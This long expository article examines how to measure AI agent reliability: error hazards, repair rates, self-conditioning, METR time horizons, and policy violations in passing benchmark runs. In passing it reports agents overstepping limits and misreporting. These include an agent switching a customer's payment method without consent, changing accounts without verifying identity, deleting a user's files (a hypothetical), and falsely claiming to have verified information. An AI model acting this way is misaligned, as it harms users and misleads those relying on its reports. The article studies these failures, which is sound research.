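| Rate | Value per step | Predicted success over 100 steps |
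|---|---|---|
| Chance that a clean run picks up an error | 3% | 5% |
| Share of steps spent contaminated | 11% | About 0.001% |
| Long-run hazard | 0.55% | 58% |

The true figure is 59%, slightly above the prediction in the last row because every run starts clean.

Annotators can mark only the step that introduces an error, or they can also mark the later steps that rely on it. This choice determines which of the first two rates a study reports. With either rule, the annotations don't show how many errors the agent later repairs.

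*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) is an example of this confusion. It interprets a fall in mean step accuracy, from 0.58 in the first third of its long runs to 0.44 in the last third, as a rising hazard. If 0.58 were the chance of surviving each step, an agent would complete a 10-step task 0.4% of the time. Step accuracy can also fall without any change in the agent's behaviour. In the three-state example, the share of viable runs that are clean drops from 100% at the start to 89%, although $q$, $r$ and $b$ never change. The paper also reports that agents rarely recover after an error, so a similar shift could plausibly explain at least some of the fall in its long runs.

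The paper also concludes that every agent with imperfect step accuracy must fall below any given reliability target on a long enough task. That is true if the hazard stays above some positive level, which is likely for current agents. But imperfect step accuracy doesn't guarantee that the hazard stays above such a level, because an agent could err often and repair every error. You also can't work out from step accuracy alone how long the task would have to be.

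High step accuracy can also be misleading. Sinha and colleagues count a step as correct if the agent updates its previous state correctly, even when that state was already wrong. In their test, which has agents keep a running total, an agent that adds one number wrongly at step 3 and makes no other mistake in 100 steps has a step accuracy of 99%, but its total is wrong from step 3 onwards. Similarly, in the real coding and command-line runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, the last step was labelled correct in about 84% of failed runs, because the agents had gone back to taking reasonable steps when the run could no longer succeed.

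A general formula shows what a forecast of success needs instead. Wang, Wen and colleagues write the chance that a run has not failed by step $N$ as

$$S_N = \prod_{t=1}^{N} (1-\lambda_t)$$

where $\lambda_t$ is the chance that the run fails at step $t$, given that it has not failed before. This holds whether or not errors are independent and whether or not agents repair them. Replacing $\lambda_t$ with the error rate is valid only if every error is fatal at once and nothing else causes failure.

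Estimating the hazard therefore requires runs with known outcomes. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) does this by fitting a model with several working states and two end states, success and failure, to complete agent records. It then calculates the chance that a run reaches success first. This also removes the need to fix the number of steps in advance. In a simple version, a clean run in the three-state model has a chance $g$ of finishing the task at each step, and its overall chance of success is

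$$\frac{g}{g + \dfrac{qb}{r+b}}$$

If an error-free run takes 25 steps on average, $g$ is 0.04. With $q$, $r$ and $b$ unchanged, the agent succeeds 87% of the time. If every error were immediately fatal, it would succeed 57% of the time, even though it would make new errors at the same rate.

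## How success falls as tasks get longer

If a run is equally likely to fail at every step, success falls exponentially as tasks get longer, whether or not the agent repairs its errors. On real tasks, success could fall more slowly, for example if a few hard tasks cause most failures. It could also fall faster if later steps are riskier than earlier ones. Researchers have reported both patterns, but we can learn very little from the shape of the decline about how often agents repair their mistakes.

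### Chains of up to 20 subtasks

The largest gap between prediction and result comes from a test of agents that work through APIs, the interfaces that programs use to exchange requests and data. In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) ran 19 models five times each on 241 single subtasks and 226 chains of up to 20 subtasks. A subtask starts with something broken. For example, a request fails because an access token has expired, and the agent has to get a new token, repeat the request and report the right value. The subtasks in a chain share one simulated service, and later ones can depend on what the agent obtained earlier.

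GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of its runs on single subtasks. If a 20-subtask chain required 20 independent successes at that rate, GPT-5.5 would pass

$$0.949^{20} \approx 35\%$$

of its runs on such chains. It actually passed 72.7%. That figure rests on only 11 chains, but even the bottom of its 90% confidence interval, 45.5%, is above the prediction. For all 19 models together, the prediction was 41.4% and the result 74.4%, leaving out two chains that no model ever passed. The gap grew with length. For chains of two subtasks, prediction and result were both about 84%.

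This gap doesn't show that agents repaired their mistakes. The pass rate on single subtasks already counts attempts in which agents made errors and fixed them, so these repairs raise both the prediction and the result. Repair could explain the gap only if agents on long chains also fixed mistakes that would have made them fail a subtask attempted alone. Wan and colleagues did not count such repairs, and they offer two other explanations.

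A chain's grade depends only on the final subtask and the earlier steps that later ones rely on, so an agent can skip much of the rest. Successful runs on 20-subtask chains had a median of 14 tool calls, fewer than one per subtask. If only six of the 20 subtasks had to succeed and fatal errors were independent, GPT-5.5 would have a success rate of $0.949^6$, or 73%, almost exactly what it achieved.

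The other explanation is that success is correlated within a run. A model that handles the early part of a simulated service tends to handle the rest, so failures concentrate in certain places. In the published counts, leaving out two chains that no agent passed, agents failed 219 runs on 20-subtask chains, and 169 of those failures came from two of the remaining nine chains. On the other seven, agents passed about 92% of runs, almost the same as on single subtasks. The fall in success therefore came mostly from a few difficult chains, not from a small risk added by each extra subtask. In nearly all of those 169 failures, the agent had left the service in the correct state but gave a final answer that the grader rejected.

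### Reports of a faster decline

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, report the opposite pattern. They tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would need. With a standard scaffold, average success was 76.3% on short tasks (up to 5 minutes), 59.8% on medium tasks (5 to 30 minutes), 50.5% on long tasks (30 minutes to 2 hours) and 52.1% on tasks over 2 hours.

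Khanal and colleagues predicted these rates by treating a medium task as two short tasks in a row and a long task as four. Qwen3 30B passed 75.8% of its short runs, so it was predicted to pass $0.758^4$, or 33%, of its long ones, but it passed 22.2%. Mistral Nemo was predicted to pass 28.6% of its medium runs and passed 12.1%. They conclude that success falls faster than it would if errors were independent, because an agent that has gone wrong tends to stay wrong.

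The same calculation for all ten models gives a less consistent result. Six did worse than predicted on medium tasks, but eight, including Mistral Nemo, did better than predicted on long tasks. Every long task takes a person at least six times as long as any short one, and if the exponent is set to six, all ten models did better than predicted on long tasks. But human time is a poor guide to the number of steps. Some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes need only four to eight tool calls, while coding tasks of that length need 15 to 25. No exponent is clearly right, so these data don't establish that success falls faster than exponentially.

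Correlated errors are also unlikely to cause a faster decline. Suppose an agent gets each of two steps wrong 10% of the time, and any error makes the run fail. The agent succeeds 81% of the time if the errors are independent, but 90% if they always occur together, because the same number of errors falls on fewer runs. For a given error rate per step, clustering generally raises the success rate, so Wan and colleagues could use it to explain results above their prediction.

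Success can fall below the prediction if later steps are riskier than earlier ones, or if the scaffold stops long runs early. Khanal and colleagues' scaffold stopped a run when it reached a limit on steps or text, or when the agent made the same call three times within six steps. Some of the stopped agents might have recovered with more time.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* contains clearer examples of a steep drop. In one test, an agent follows a chain of nodes and has to inspect each node to find the next. GPT-4o-mini succeeded in every run with two or four links, 20% of runs with eight and 7% with 16. If the chance of failure were the same at each link, 20% success with eight links would imply about 45% with four. The published percentages could come from as few as 15 runs at each length, so the exact rates are uncertain, but a fall from 100% to 20% is too large to be chance.

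This drop may not reflect how current agents handle their own mistakes. The nine models in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* are all small or old by the standards of late 2026. About 21% of runs contained a reply that the software could not read as a valid action, and this became more common on longer tasks. Step accuracy also fell during long runs, which is the paper's other evidence of a rising hazard, but that fall may come partly from earlier errors that agents carried forward.

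The paper's low recovery rate may also reflect its test tasks. In three of the four, the agent mainly follows a series of instructions, such as changes to account balances, and little in them would reveal an earlier mistake. A coding agent that can run tests is much more likely to notice one.

### Errors that make later errors more likely

Sinha and colleagues ran a more controlled test of whether errors lead to more errors. They gave a model a list of common words, each paired with a number. At each turn they named a word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so a fall in accuracy reflects new errors rather than old ones carried forward.

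Models that answered without reasoning first became less accurate as the runs went on. Qwen3 32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested this way, had less than a 50% chance of an error-free run within 15 turns. Either the growing length of the conversation or the mistakes in it could have caused this, so Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors and then measured accuracy at turn 100.

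Both causes mattered. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, and it fell further as the share of errors in the history rose. Much larger models, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history but still did worse after a flawed one. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of past errors self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to predict likely text tends to continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes.

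This is strong evidence because the experimenters set the error rate, so harder tasks can't explain the result. However, they left the inserted errors uncorrected. An agent that repairs a mistake usually still has both the mistake and the correction in its context, and the experiment doesn't show whether that is as harmful.

*Contextual Drag* (2026) reports that recognising an error doesn't always remove its influence. In the cases it examines, a model had a wrong draft solution in its context and correctly judged it to be wrong. On the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, GPT-OSS-20B still did much worse than when it had no draft. Models in the Nemotron family partly recovered, and some did better than they had without a draft.

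Some later models seem to avoid self-conditioning, at least on the running-total task. Qwen3 models that reason before answering were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to find the right answer rather than continue the pattern of earlier answers, or that the models may benefit from starting each turn without their earlier reasoning in the context. GPT-OSS-20B also reasons before answering, so reasoning alone is probably not enough to prevent self-conditioning.

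The evidence on newer models is thinner. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that wrong answers earlier in a conversation can lead models to make mistakes even on problems where they were initially confident. The correlation between a model's accuracy on individual problems with and without such errors in the context was 0.13 for GPT-4.1, 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A high correlation means the same problems stayed relatively easy, but accuracy could still have dropped on all of them, so the correlations don't show which models escaped the effect.

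Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in annotated failures from more realistic benchmarks. They judged that something similar occurred in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (simulated shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). In one case, an agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. An agent could also repeat mistakes because the task is hard, so these percentages are much weaker evidence than the results from the rewritten histories.

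If errors harm later steps by staying in the context, deleting old turns might help. Deleting them helped on the running-total task, where the latest answer contains everything the model needs. But in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, shortening the history made success fall faster as tasks got longer, perhaps because agents lost information they still needed.

Self-conditioning begins only after an error, so it causes failures in runs where the agent could otherwise have recovered. Its effect on the success rate therefore depends on how often agents repair their errors.

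### The half-life of an agent

The best-known data on longer tasks come from METR, a research organisation that measures task length by how long human experts take. For each model, METR fits a curve of success against human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%, so it measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for METR's early data, which covered 170 tasks. He suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a human would need, so that success on a task of length $t$ is

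$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

where $h$ is the 50% time horizon, or the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The formula also implies that the 80% time horizon should be $\ln 0.8 / \ln 0.5$, or about 32%, of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated horizons of 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 25%. Ord considered that close enough, given the noise in the data.

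Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the whole task, and that agents are "not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes". The point about recovery doesn't follow from the fit, because an agent that makes an error on 1% of steps and repairs none has the same half-life as one that makes an error on 5% of steps and immediately repairs 80% of them.

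Ord also noticed that human success fell more slowly than a constant hazard would predict. People succeeded on about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours. With a constant hazard, they would have succeeded on about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. He suggested that people may be better at correcting failed subtasks, or that the data may mix people of different ability.

Later analyses found a similar pattern for AI agents. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve,

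$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^{\kappa}}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the time scale and $\kappa$ sets the shape. The hazard is constant if $\kappa$ is 1 and falls over time if $\kappa$ is below 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, with the best models mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 and humans at about 0.37. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew his earlier hypothesis and concluded that the hazard probably falls as a task goes on.

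A falling hazard is not necessarily a sign of recovery. Hamilton suggests that agents succeed by overcoming problems over time, but his Weibull curve fitted no better overall than METR's own, with each fitting better for seven models. METR (2026) compared a wider range of curves on about 230 tasks and also found that several, including the Weibull, predicted results on unseen tasks about equally well.

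The human times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. This noise mixes longer and shorter tasks, which flattens the curve and can make a constant hazard look like a falling one.

A mixture of easy and hard tasks has the same effect, a possibility Ord raised in a 2025 footnote. If each task has its own constant hazard, the average success rate falls more slowly than an exponential, because easy tasks account for a growing share of the successes as length increases. The differences between tasks are large. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people 1.5 to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

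### Why a success curve can't give the repair rate

A hypothetical example shows how large the problem is. Suppose that at every task length, half of the tasks are easy, with a constant 0.2% chance of failing at each step, and half are hard, with a constant 4% chance.

| Steps in the task | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Success on all tasks | Average hazard of runs still viable |
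|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98% | 66% | 82% | 1.7% |
| 25 | 95% | 36% | 66% | 1.2% |
| 50 | 90% | 13% | 52% | 0.7% |
| 100 | 82% | 2% | 42% | 0.3% |

The average hazard falls by more than four-fifths between steps 10 and 100, although no agent becomes any safer during a run. At least four kinds of agent could produce exactly the same overall success rates:

- An agent that never repairs anything but makes errors 20 times as often on hard tasks as on easy ones.
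- An agent that makes errors on 4% of steps everywhere, and repairs 95% of them on easy tasks and none on hard tasks.
- An agent that finds all tasks equally hard but gets better at repair as it learns its way around each one, so that its hazard falls from 2.1% at the first step to 0.3% by step 100.
- An agent that finds all tasks equally hard but misunderstands the task at the start of half its runs, which raises its hazard for the rest of the run.

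Errors could even make further errors more likely within each task while the overall curve suggests the opposite. Ruiqi Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that if a curve of METR's type is shallow enough, tasks with falling, constant or rising hazards can all produce it exactly, given the right variation in difficulty. More data of the same kind would measure the curve more precisely but would not settle which explanation is right.

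### Data that would separate the explanations

Running each task several times helps show whether the cause is a mixture of easy and hard tasks. In the example, the overall success rate at 100 steps is 41.8%. If the tasks are a mixture, two runs of the same task will both succeed 34% of the time, because success on one run suggests that the task is easy. If all tasks are equally hard, both will succeed only 17% of the time ($0.418^2$).

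Ruiqi Zhao uses repeated runs to test how the hazard changes within a task. If a task has a constant hazard $\lambda$ per minute, the chance that two runs of length $t$ both succeed is

$$e^{-\lambda t} \times e^{-\lambda t} = e^{-\lambda(2t)}$$

which is also the chance that one run succeeds on a task twice as long. This still holds when tasks vary in difficulty, as long as the variation is the same at every length. If the hazard rises during a task, pairs of runs will succeed more often than single runs on tasks twice as long. If it falls, they will succeed less often.

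This test gave no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model in METR's records. For the five strongest models in METR's original dataset, the results suggested that the hazard rises on average over at least part of the range of task lengths. Results from the newer dataset were less clear, and none of the ten strongest models showed a clear rise when Zhao used only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions.

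The test also assumes that a long task is like a short one continued for longer. If long tasks are harder for agents than expected from how long they take humans, the hazard would appear to rise even if it were constant within each task. Ruiqi Zhao proposes checking this by testing agents repeatedly on the same task, cut off at several points.

Repeated runs still can't distinguish an agent that makes few errors from one that makes many and repairs most of them, since both can have the same hazard. Telling them apart requires labels for individual steps in both failed and successful runs. For each error, annotators would record when it began and ended, and whether the task could still succeed in between. These labels could be used to estimate separately how often agents make errors, how often they repair them, and how often an unrepaired error ruins the run.

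The same labels could show whether one error makes others more likely. Researchers could compare the rate of new errors before an agent's first mistake with the rate after it has repaired one, at similar points in runs of the same task. If the rate is higher after a repair, the repaired mistake may still be causing errors. Existing data aren't sufficient for this comparison. Duan and colleagues' ReInBench records when errors begin and when agents recover from them, but it normally has only one run per model and task. Rahman and colleagues found that wrong steps are far more common after a wrong step than after a correct one, but their figure doesn't separate new errors from old ones that continue.

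Even with complete labels, comparing runs with and without naturally occurring errors could mislead, because the runs where the agent has already made a mistake may be harder ones. Inserting the same error into some runs and not others, as Sinha and colleagues did with the running total, would remove that difference in difficulty.

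## What a pass or fail score leaves out

Two passing runs can differ in how much they cost, what they damage and how likely the agent is to pass again. Three studies from 2026 examined how agents worked in the runs they passed. The share of those runs with something wrong ranged from a tenth to more than four-fifths, mostly because the studies counted different things as wrong.

### Four runs with the same score

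Four runs on the date-format task could all pass in different ways. In one, the agent goes straight to the right file. In another, it edits the wrong file, sees a test fail and restores the file. A third agent writes that the project has three date tests when it has four, but never uses the number. The fourth needs disk space for its trial export, so it deletes the user's old exports, and the hidden tests don't check for that.

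| Run | What it suggests about the next run | Cost | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | The agent can do this kind of task, but how it handles a mistake is unknown. | Low | Unknown if something goes wrong |
| Repaired mistake | The agent will probably cope where a test exposes its mistake. Elsewhere it may not. | Some extra steps | Low if its actions can be undone |
| Dormant error | The agent may miscount again when the count matters. | No extra | Depends on the next task |
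| Unchecked damage | The agent will probably pass again, and may delete files again. | Low for the agent, perhaps high for the user | High |

One run is weak evidence for any of these predictions. But over many runs, damage that the scoring doesn't check for adds up. If an agent passes 95% of 1,000 tasks and deletes important files in 2% of those passes, 19 users lose files and the agent still scores 95%. It would rank above a more careful agent that passes 93%.

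### AgentLens and lucky passes

In *AGENTLENS*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) tried to separate orderly successes from chaotic ones automatically. They started with 2,614 runs by eight models on 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks, all under the OpenHands scaffold. Their method needs at least five passing runs per task, so they kept 47 tasks with 1,815 runs, 1,136 of which passed.

The software labels each step as exploration (reading and searching), implementation (editing), verification (such as running tests) or orchestration (planning and bookkeeping). It then merges five passing runs on the same task into a branching reference. Runs that start the same way share a path until they diverge, so the reference holds several accepted routes. The software never scores a run against a reference that includes it.

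Each run gets a score from 0 to 100. How much of the closest reference route the run covers determines 25% of the score. Another 25% is for coherence, which rewards moving forward from exploration to implementation to verification and penalises going back or blindly repeating an action. Three other comparisons with the reference make up 40%, and the last 10% is for passing. A passing run is "Ideal" at 70 or above, "Solid" from 47 up to 70, and "Lucky" below 47.

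By these rules, 229 of the passing runs were Ideal, 785 were Solid and 122 (10.7%) were Lucky. The Lucky share varied widely between models.

| Model | Pass rate | Rank by pass rate | Rank by quality of passing runs | Lucky share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 87.9% | 1 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.8% | 2 | 1 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 3 | 6 | 18.7% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 64.6% | 4 | 7 | 19.4% |
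| GPT-4.1 | 59.9% | 5 | 8 | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 45.9% | 6 | 5 | 15.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.9% | 7 | 4 | 7.6% |
| GPT-4o | 34.9% | 8 | 3 | 4.1% |

GPT-4o rises five places to third because the quality ranking covers only the runs it passed. It fails almost two-thirds of the time, so its rank here isn't a reason to prefer it. But the order stayed the same on the 22 tasks that every model solved at least once, so easier tasks alone don't explain its rank.

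Sahoo and colleagues divide the Lucky runs into five types. The largest is brute force (42 runs), in which the agent repeats or cycles through the same steps until something works. These runs used about 857,000 tokens on average. In 41 runs, the agent made an incomplete fix, and the tests didn't cover the missing part. Another 19 runs were very short and had no verification. They used 34,000 tokens on average, and 17 of them came from Opus 4.6. In five runs, all by GPT-4.1, the agent explored far too much. One of these used 2.6 million tokens on a one-line fix and continued for 57 steps after the tests had passed.

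The other 15 Lucky runs took a valid route that the reference didn't contain. Calling them lucky is a mistake, as Sahoo and colleagues more or less acknowledge. Excluding them lowers the Lucky share to 9.4%.

Some of the remaining cases look like faults in the benchmark or the records. One task from the Python library Requests accounts for 16 of the 122 Lucky runs. In one, GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a script to reproduce the bug but never edited the library. In another, GPT-4.1 made no edit in 34 steps. The hidden tests are supposed to fail on the original code, so neither run should have passed unless the tests don't work as intended or the records are missing an edit.

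It is also unproven that these passes were lucky in the ordinary sense, meaning that the agent would probably fail if it tried again. The dataset has nearly five runs per model and task on average, so researchers could test this by checking whether a model with a Lucky pass on a task fails its other attempts more often. Sahoo and colleagues don't report that comparison. They show that a closely related score is usually higher for passing runs than for failing ones, but that doesn't test whether Lucky passes are hard to repeat.

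### Whether a repair lowers the score

A good repair costs something under this system, but usually not much. The formula for coherence is roughly

$$\frac{\text{forward moves}}{\text{forward moves} + \text{backward moves}} \times \left(1 - \frac{\text{blind retries}}{\text{all moves}}\right)$$

where a move is a change from one step to the next, and staying in the same stage counts only towards "all moves". In the eight-step run from the first section, the agent moves forward four times and back once, when the failed test sends it to read more code. It has no blind retries, so its coherence is 0.8, compared with 1.0 for the agent that went straight to the right file. With a weight of 25%, the difference is five points.

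The detour also lowers two of the scores that compare the run with the reference, which together carry 22% of the weight. Even if both fell by half, the run would lose only 16 points in total and would still be rated Ideal if it otherwise matched the reference.

A longer detour can push a sound run into the Lucky group. GPT-5.2-Codex began a task on the plotting library Matplotlib by searching the wrong directory. It then found the correct path, reproduced the bug, fixed it with one edit, and tested the fix and some edge cases. The software counted 12 of its 18 steps as wasted, gave the run a coherence of 0.20 and classed it as brute force. The run was wasteful, but it did not pass by luck, because the agent found its own mistake and tested its fix.

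Among all passing runs, the software found regression loops, in which the agent goes back to earlier work, in 47.6% of Ideal runs and only 18.0% of Lucky ones, so going back is not a sign of a bad score. Ideal runs tend to be longer and more thorough, which gives the agent more chances to go back. The software also ignores a detour that is already in the reference, so a mistake that many successful agents make can become part of the accepted route.

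### Passing runs that break the rules

Coding agents mostly change files, but customer-service agents also make promises to people and must follow company policy. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) checked for violations in τ-bench, a benchmark where agents serve simulated airline and retail customers. They tested three models and ran each task four times.

A success counted in full only if it met six requirements. The agent had to follow policy, describe policy correctly, report data correctly, do what it said it had done, respect the customer's wishes and answer the customer's questions. A model, GPT-5, judged each requirement as met (1) or not met (0), and the score for a run was

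$$U' = U \times I_1 \times I_2 \times \cdots \times I_6$$

where $U$ is 1 if the run passed the benchmark. A single violation at any step therefore reduces the score to zero.

| Model and domain | Passed | Passed and met all six requirements | Share of passes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
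| Kimi K2 Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral Large 3, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral Large 3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

In retail, Mistral ranks above Kimi on the ordinary score but below it once violations count. Counting violations has an even larger effect on consistency. GPT-5 passed all four attempts on 58% of retail tasks, but passed all four without a violation on only 24%.

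Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline passes that the judge had flagged and confirmed violations in 124 of them. This check doesn't show how many violations the judge missed.

A run can pass even when the agent makes a mistake that could harm the user. In one of Kimi's airline runs, a customer wanted the cheapest economy flight on the following day, and the agent booked exactly the flights the benchmark expected. But it told the customer that the second flight left at 5 pm, when the booking system listed 11 pm. The run passed because the database was correct, but a real customer could have waited six hours at the airport.

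The same run also contains a repair that broke a rule. The agent tried to process the change with a travel certificate, as the customer had asked, and the system rejected it. The agent then switched to a gift card without asking for the customer's consent, which policy required. This fixed a technical error but was a more serious error itself. A definition of recovery that accepts any valid way around an obstacle could still count it as a success.

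Cao and colleagues give no credit for corrections. In one GPT-5 run, a customer with a family emergency said she didn't want a transfer to a human under any circumstances, and the agent tried to transfer her anyway. She objected, and the agent went back to helping her. The violation counts the same as if the agent had insisted. Severity doesn't affect the score either, so a slightly wrong description of the baggage rules counts as much as an unauthorised payment.

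### Violations with little effect

Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) report the highest figure in *Willful Disobedience*. Their tool, AgentPex, uses a language model to extract rules from an agent's instructions and checks the run against them. They applied it to 424 runs by three older models on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a perfect benchmark score in 58 runs, and AgentPex found at least one violation in 48 of them (83%).

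Most of the violations were trivial in effect. The instructions said not to write to the customer and call a tool in the same message, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this 449 times, which accounts for most of the 723 violations in its runs. It happened in all but 12 of the 140 runs, so at least 46 of the 48 perfect runs with a violation must have had this one. Sharma and colleagues don't report how many of them also had a more serious violation, so the 83% is very weak evidence of harm.

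Some other violations are also debatable. In one perfect run, the agent cancelled two duplicate bookings and told the customer that her itinerary now made more sense, which AgentPex flagged as a subjective comment. It also marked the agent down for not looking up the bookings again afterwards. Checking would have been sensible, but that step came from a language model's predicted plan for the task.

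The tool found more worrying behaviour in another model. Seven times, o4-mini changed a customer's account without verifying the customer's identity. It never combined a message with a tool call, so ranking the models by number of violations would have rewarded it for avoiding that harmless habit and hidden the security problem.

AgentPex gives some credit for repair. For rules about the order of actions, it treats a forbidden action as severe if it succeeded, moderate if the agent attempted it and then corrected it, and minor if it was caught before it ran. This is fairer than giving all three a zero. But the extracted rules overlap, so an agent can lose points under several of them for one mistake.

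### The case for outcome grading

Most users want the bug fixed or the flight changed and don't care how many files the agent opened first. If two agents produce the same files at the same cost and risk, it is hard to say why the one with the tidier record should score higher. When a repaired mistake adds ten seconds to a run, that delay is its only effect on the user.

Process scores can also underrate good work. In the AgentLens data, about 53% of passing runs took a coherent route that differed from the reference, and a score based mainly on similarity to earlier successes would have marked them down. For this reason, Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* and Anthropic both advise against enforcing a fixed sequence of tool calls on complex tasks.

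Even tests of the result can be too narrow. Anthropic describes a τ²-bench flight-booking task in which Claude Opus 4.5 failed the test as written but found a better solution for the customer through a loophole in the airline's policy. Each added rule about how an agent should work makes it more likely that a test will fail a good solution.

Rewarding a clean record is also risky. If backtracking lowers the score, a developer who trains agents to raise it may get agents that investigate less or don't admit an earlier step was wrong. Honest exploration looks untidy because it includes steps that only rule out a wrong idea, and some of those are among the most useful in a run.

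Labels for individual steps are expensive and unreliable. Trained annotators in Qi and colleagues' study often disagreed about whether an agent had repaired an error. Labeling with a model is cheaper. AgentPex, for example, costs about two cents and takes two minutes per run. But a model's labels can vary from one time to the next, and people still have to check them. A team that runs thousands of agents a day would also get more warnings than anyone could read.

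### Reporting more than the outcome

These are strong reasons not to replace the pass rate with a process score, but weaker reasons to report only the pass rate, because much of what it leaves out can be measured without judging whether the agent used a proper method.

Repeated runs help show whether an agent passed a task by luck. Anthropic recommends reporting pass^k, the chance that an agent passes all $k$ attempts at a task. An agent with a 75% chance of passing each attempt has only a 42% chance of passing three in a row. This measure still uses only outcomes, so agents aren't penalised for taking unusual routes. Resource use is also easy to report, since the software can count steps, tool calls and tokens.

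Finding leftover damage requires checking more of the final state. In the date-format example, comparing the user's files before and after the run would reveal the deleted exports. But the check has to permit a broad range of changes. In the GPT-5 run with the family emergency, the agent correctly refused to cancel or change the simulated customer's ticket and offered her a new booking. She accepted but ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never made the booking, and the run passed. If the agent had made the booking, the run would have failed, because the benchmark required the database to stay unchanged.

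A check of the final state would still miss the wrong departure time that Kimi gave its customer, or the research agent's false claim in TELBench that it had verified every clue. To catch such errors, a person or a model has to compare what the agent told the user with what the agent had seen. Measuring repair also requires labelled steps, though a sample of runs is enough.

An invented example shows what such a report could add.

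| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs passed | 80% | 80% |
| Tasks passed three times out of three | 74% | 55% |
| Median tokens per passing run | 60,000 | 240,000 |
| Errors repaired per run | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Errors left unrepaired per run | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Passing runs with unwanted changes left behind | 1% | 6% |

The second agent has the higher repair rate, 88% compared with 83%, but is the worse choice for nearly any purpose. A report should therefore give the repair rate alongside the number of errors left unrepaired and how much work the repairs took.

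### Successful runs as training data

The difference between clean and messy passes also matters when developers train new models. In a common method called supervised fine-tuning, they run a strong agent on many tasks, keep the runs that pass, and train another model to reproduce what the agent wrote at each step, given everything before it.

The method teaches the model to copy mistakes as well as repairs. From the eight-step run, the model would learn to investigate further after a failed test, which is useful. It would also learn to open the first file it finds and edit it without checking, as the agent did at steps 2 and 3. That habit applies at the start of an ordinary task, before anything has gone wrong that would call for the repair.

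Successful runs often include repaired mistakes. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) manually analysed successful runs on 36 tasks by agents trained in four different ways. In 39% to 44% of these runs, the agent hit an error and then repaired it. In the others, it anticipated the problem.

Developers can keep a mistake in the record without training the model to imitate it. They do this by masking the faulty step, which means leaving it out of the loss, the measure of how far the model's predictions are from the target text. The model still reads the mistake and the error message but learns only from the steps around them. *SWE-Lego* (2026) reports that masking raised a coding model's results by over two points. *RS-Claw-Evolution* (2026) uses the same technique for agents that analyse satellite and aerial images.

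*SWE-Lego* finds the faulty steps to mask by searching for error messages, but deliberately ignores error messages from test runs. It would therefore miss the wrong edit in the date-format run, which produced no error message and was discovered only when a test failed. Masking such mistakes would require the same step labels that make process grading expensive.

Reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for passing, has a milder version of the problem. In the usual form, every step of an attempt, including any mistake, gets the same credit. Over many attempts, mistakes that lower the chance of passing appear more often in failures, so training should gradually discourage them, but wasteful habits that don't affect the result could survive.

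### Training on recovery

Several groups have gone further and trained models mainly on the recovery. To build ReTerm, Xie and colleagues ran a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on command-line tasks and saved the state of the computer whenever the model failed. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then took over from that state. They told it that the attempt had failed but not why. They kept about 10,000 successful recoveries and used 6,000 for fine-tuning, computing the loss on the stronger model's recovery but not on the failed attempt before it.

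They then used reinforcement learning in which the model also practised on its own failures. After a failed attempt, the software restored the final state and let the model make 16 separate attempts to complete the task from there. The table shows the results on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

| Training | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 20.2% |
| Fine-tuning on recoveries | 25.8% |
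| Standard reinforcement learning | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with recovery practice | 34.8% |

Recovery practice added 6.8 points over standard reinforcement learning. That is only about six of the 89 tasks, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain. The trained model's score on a 2025 mathematics competition also rose, from 73.3% to 93.3%, although those problems involve no work in a terminal. Some of the overall improvement is therefore probably not specific to recovery.

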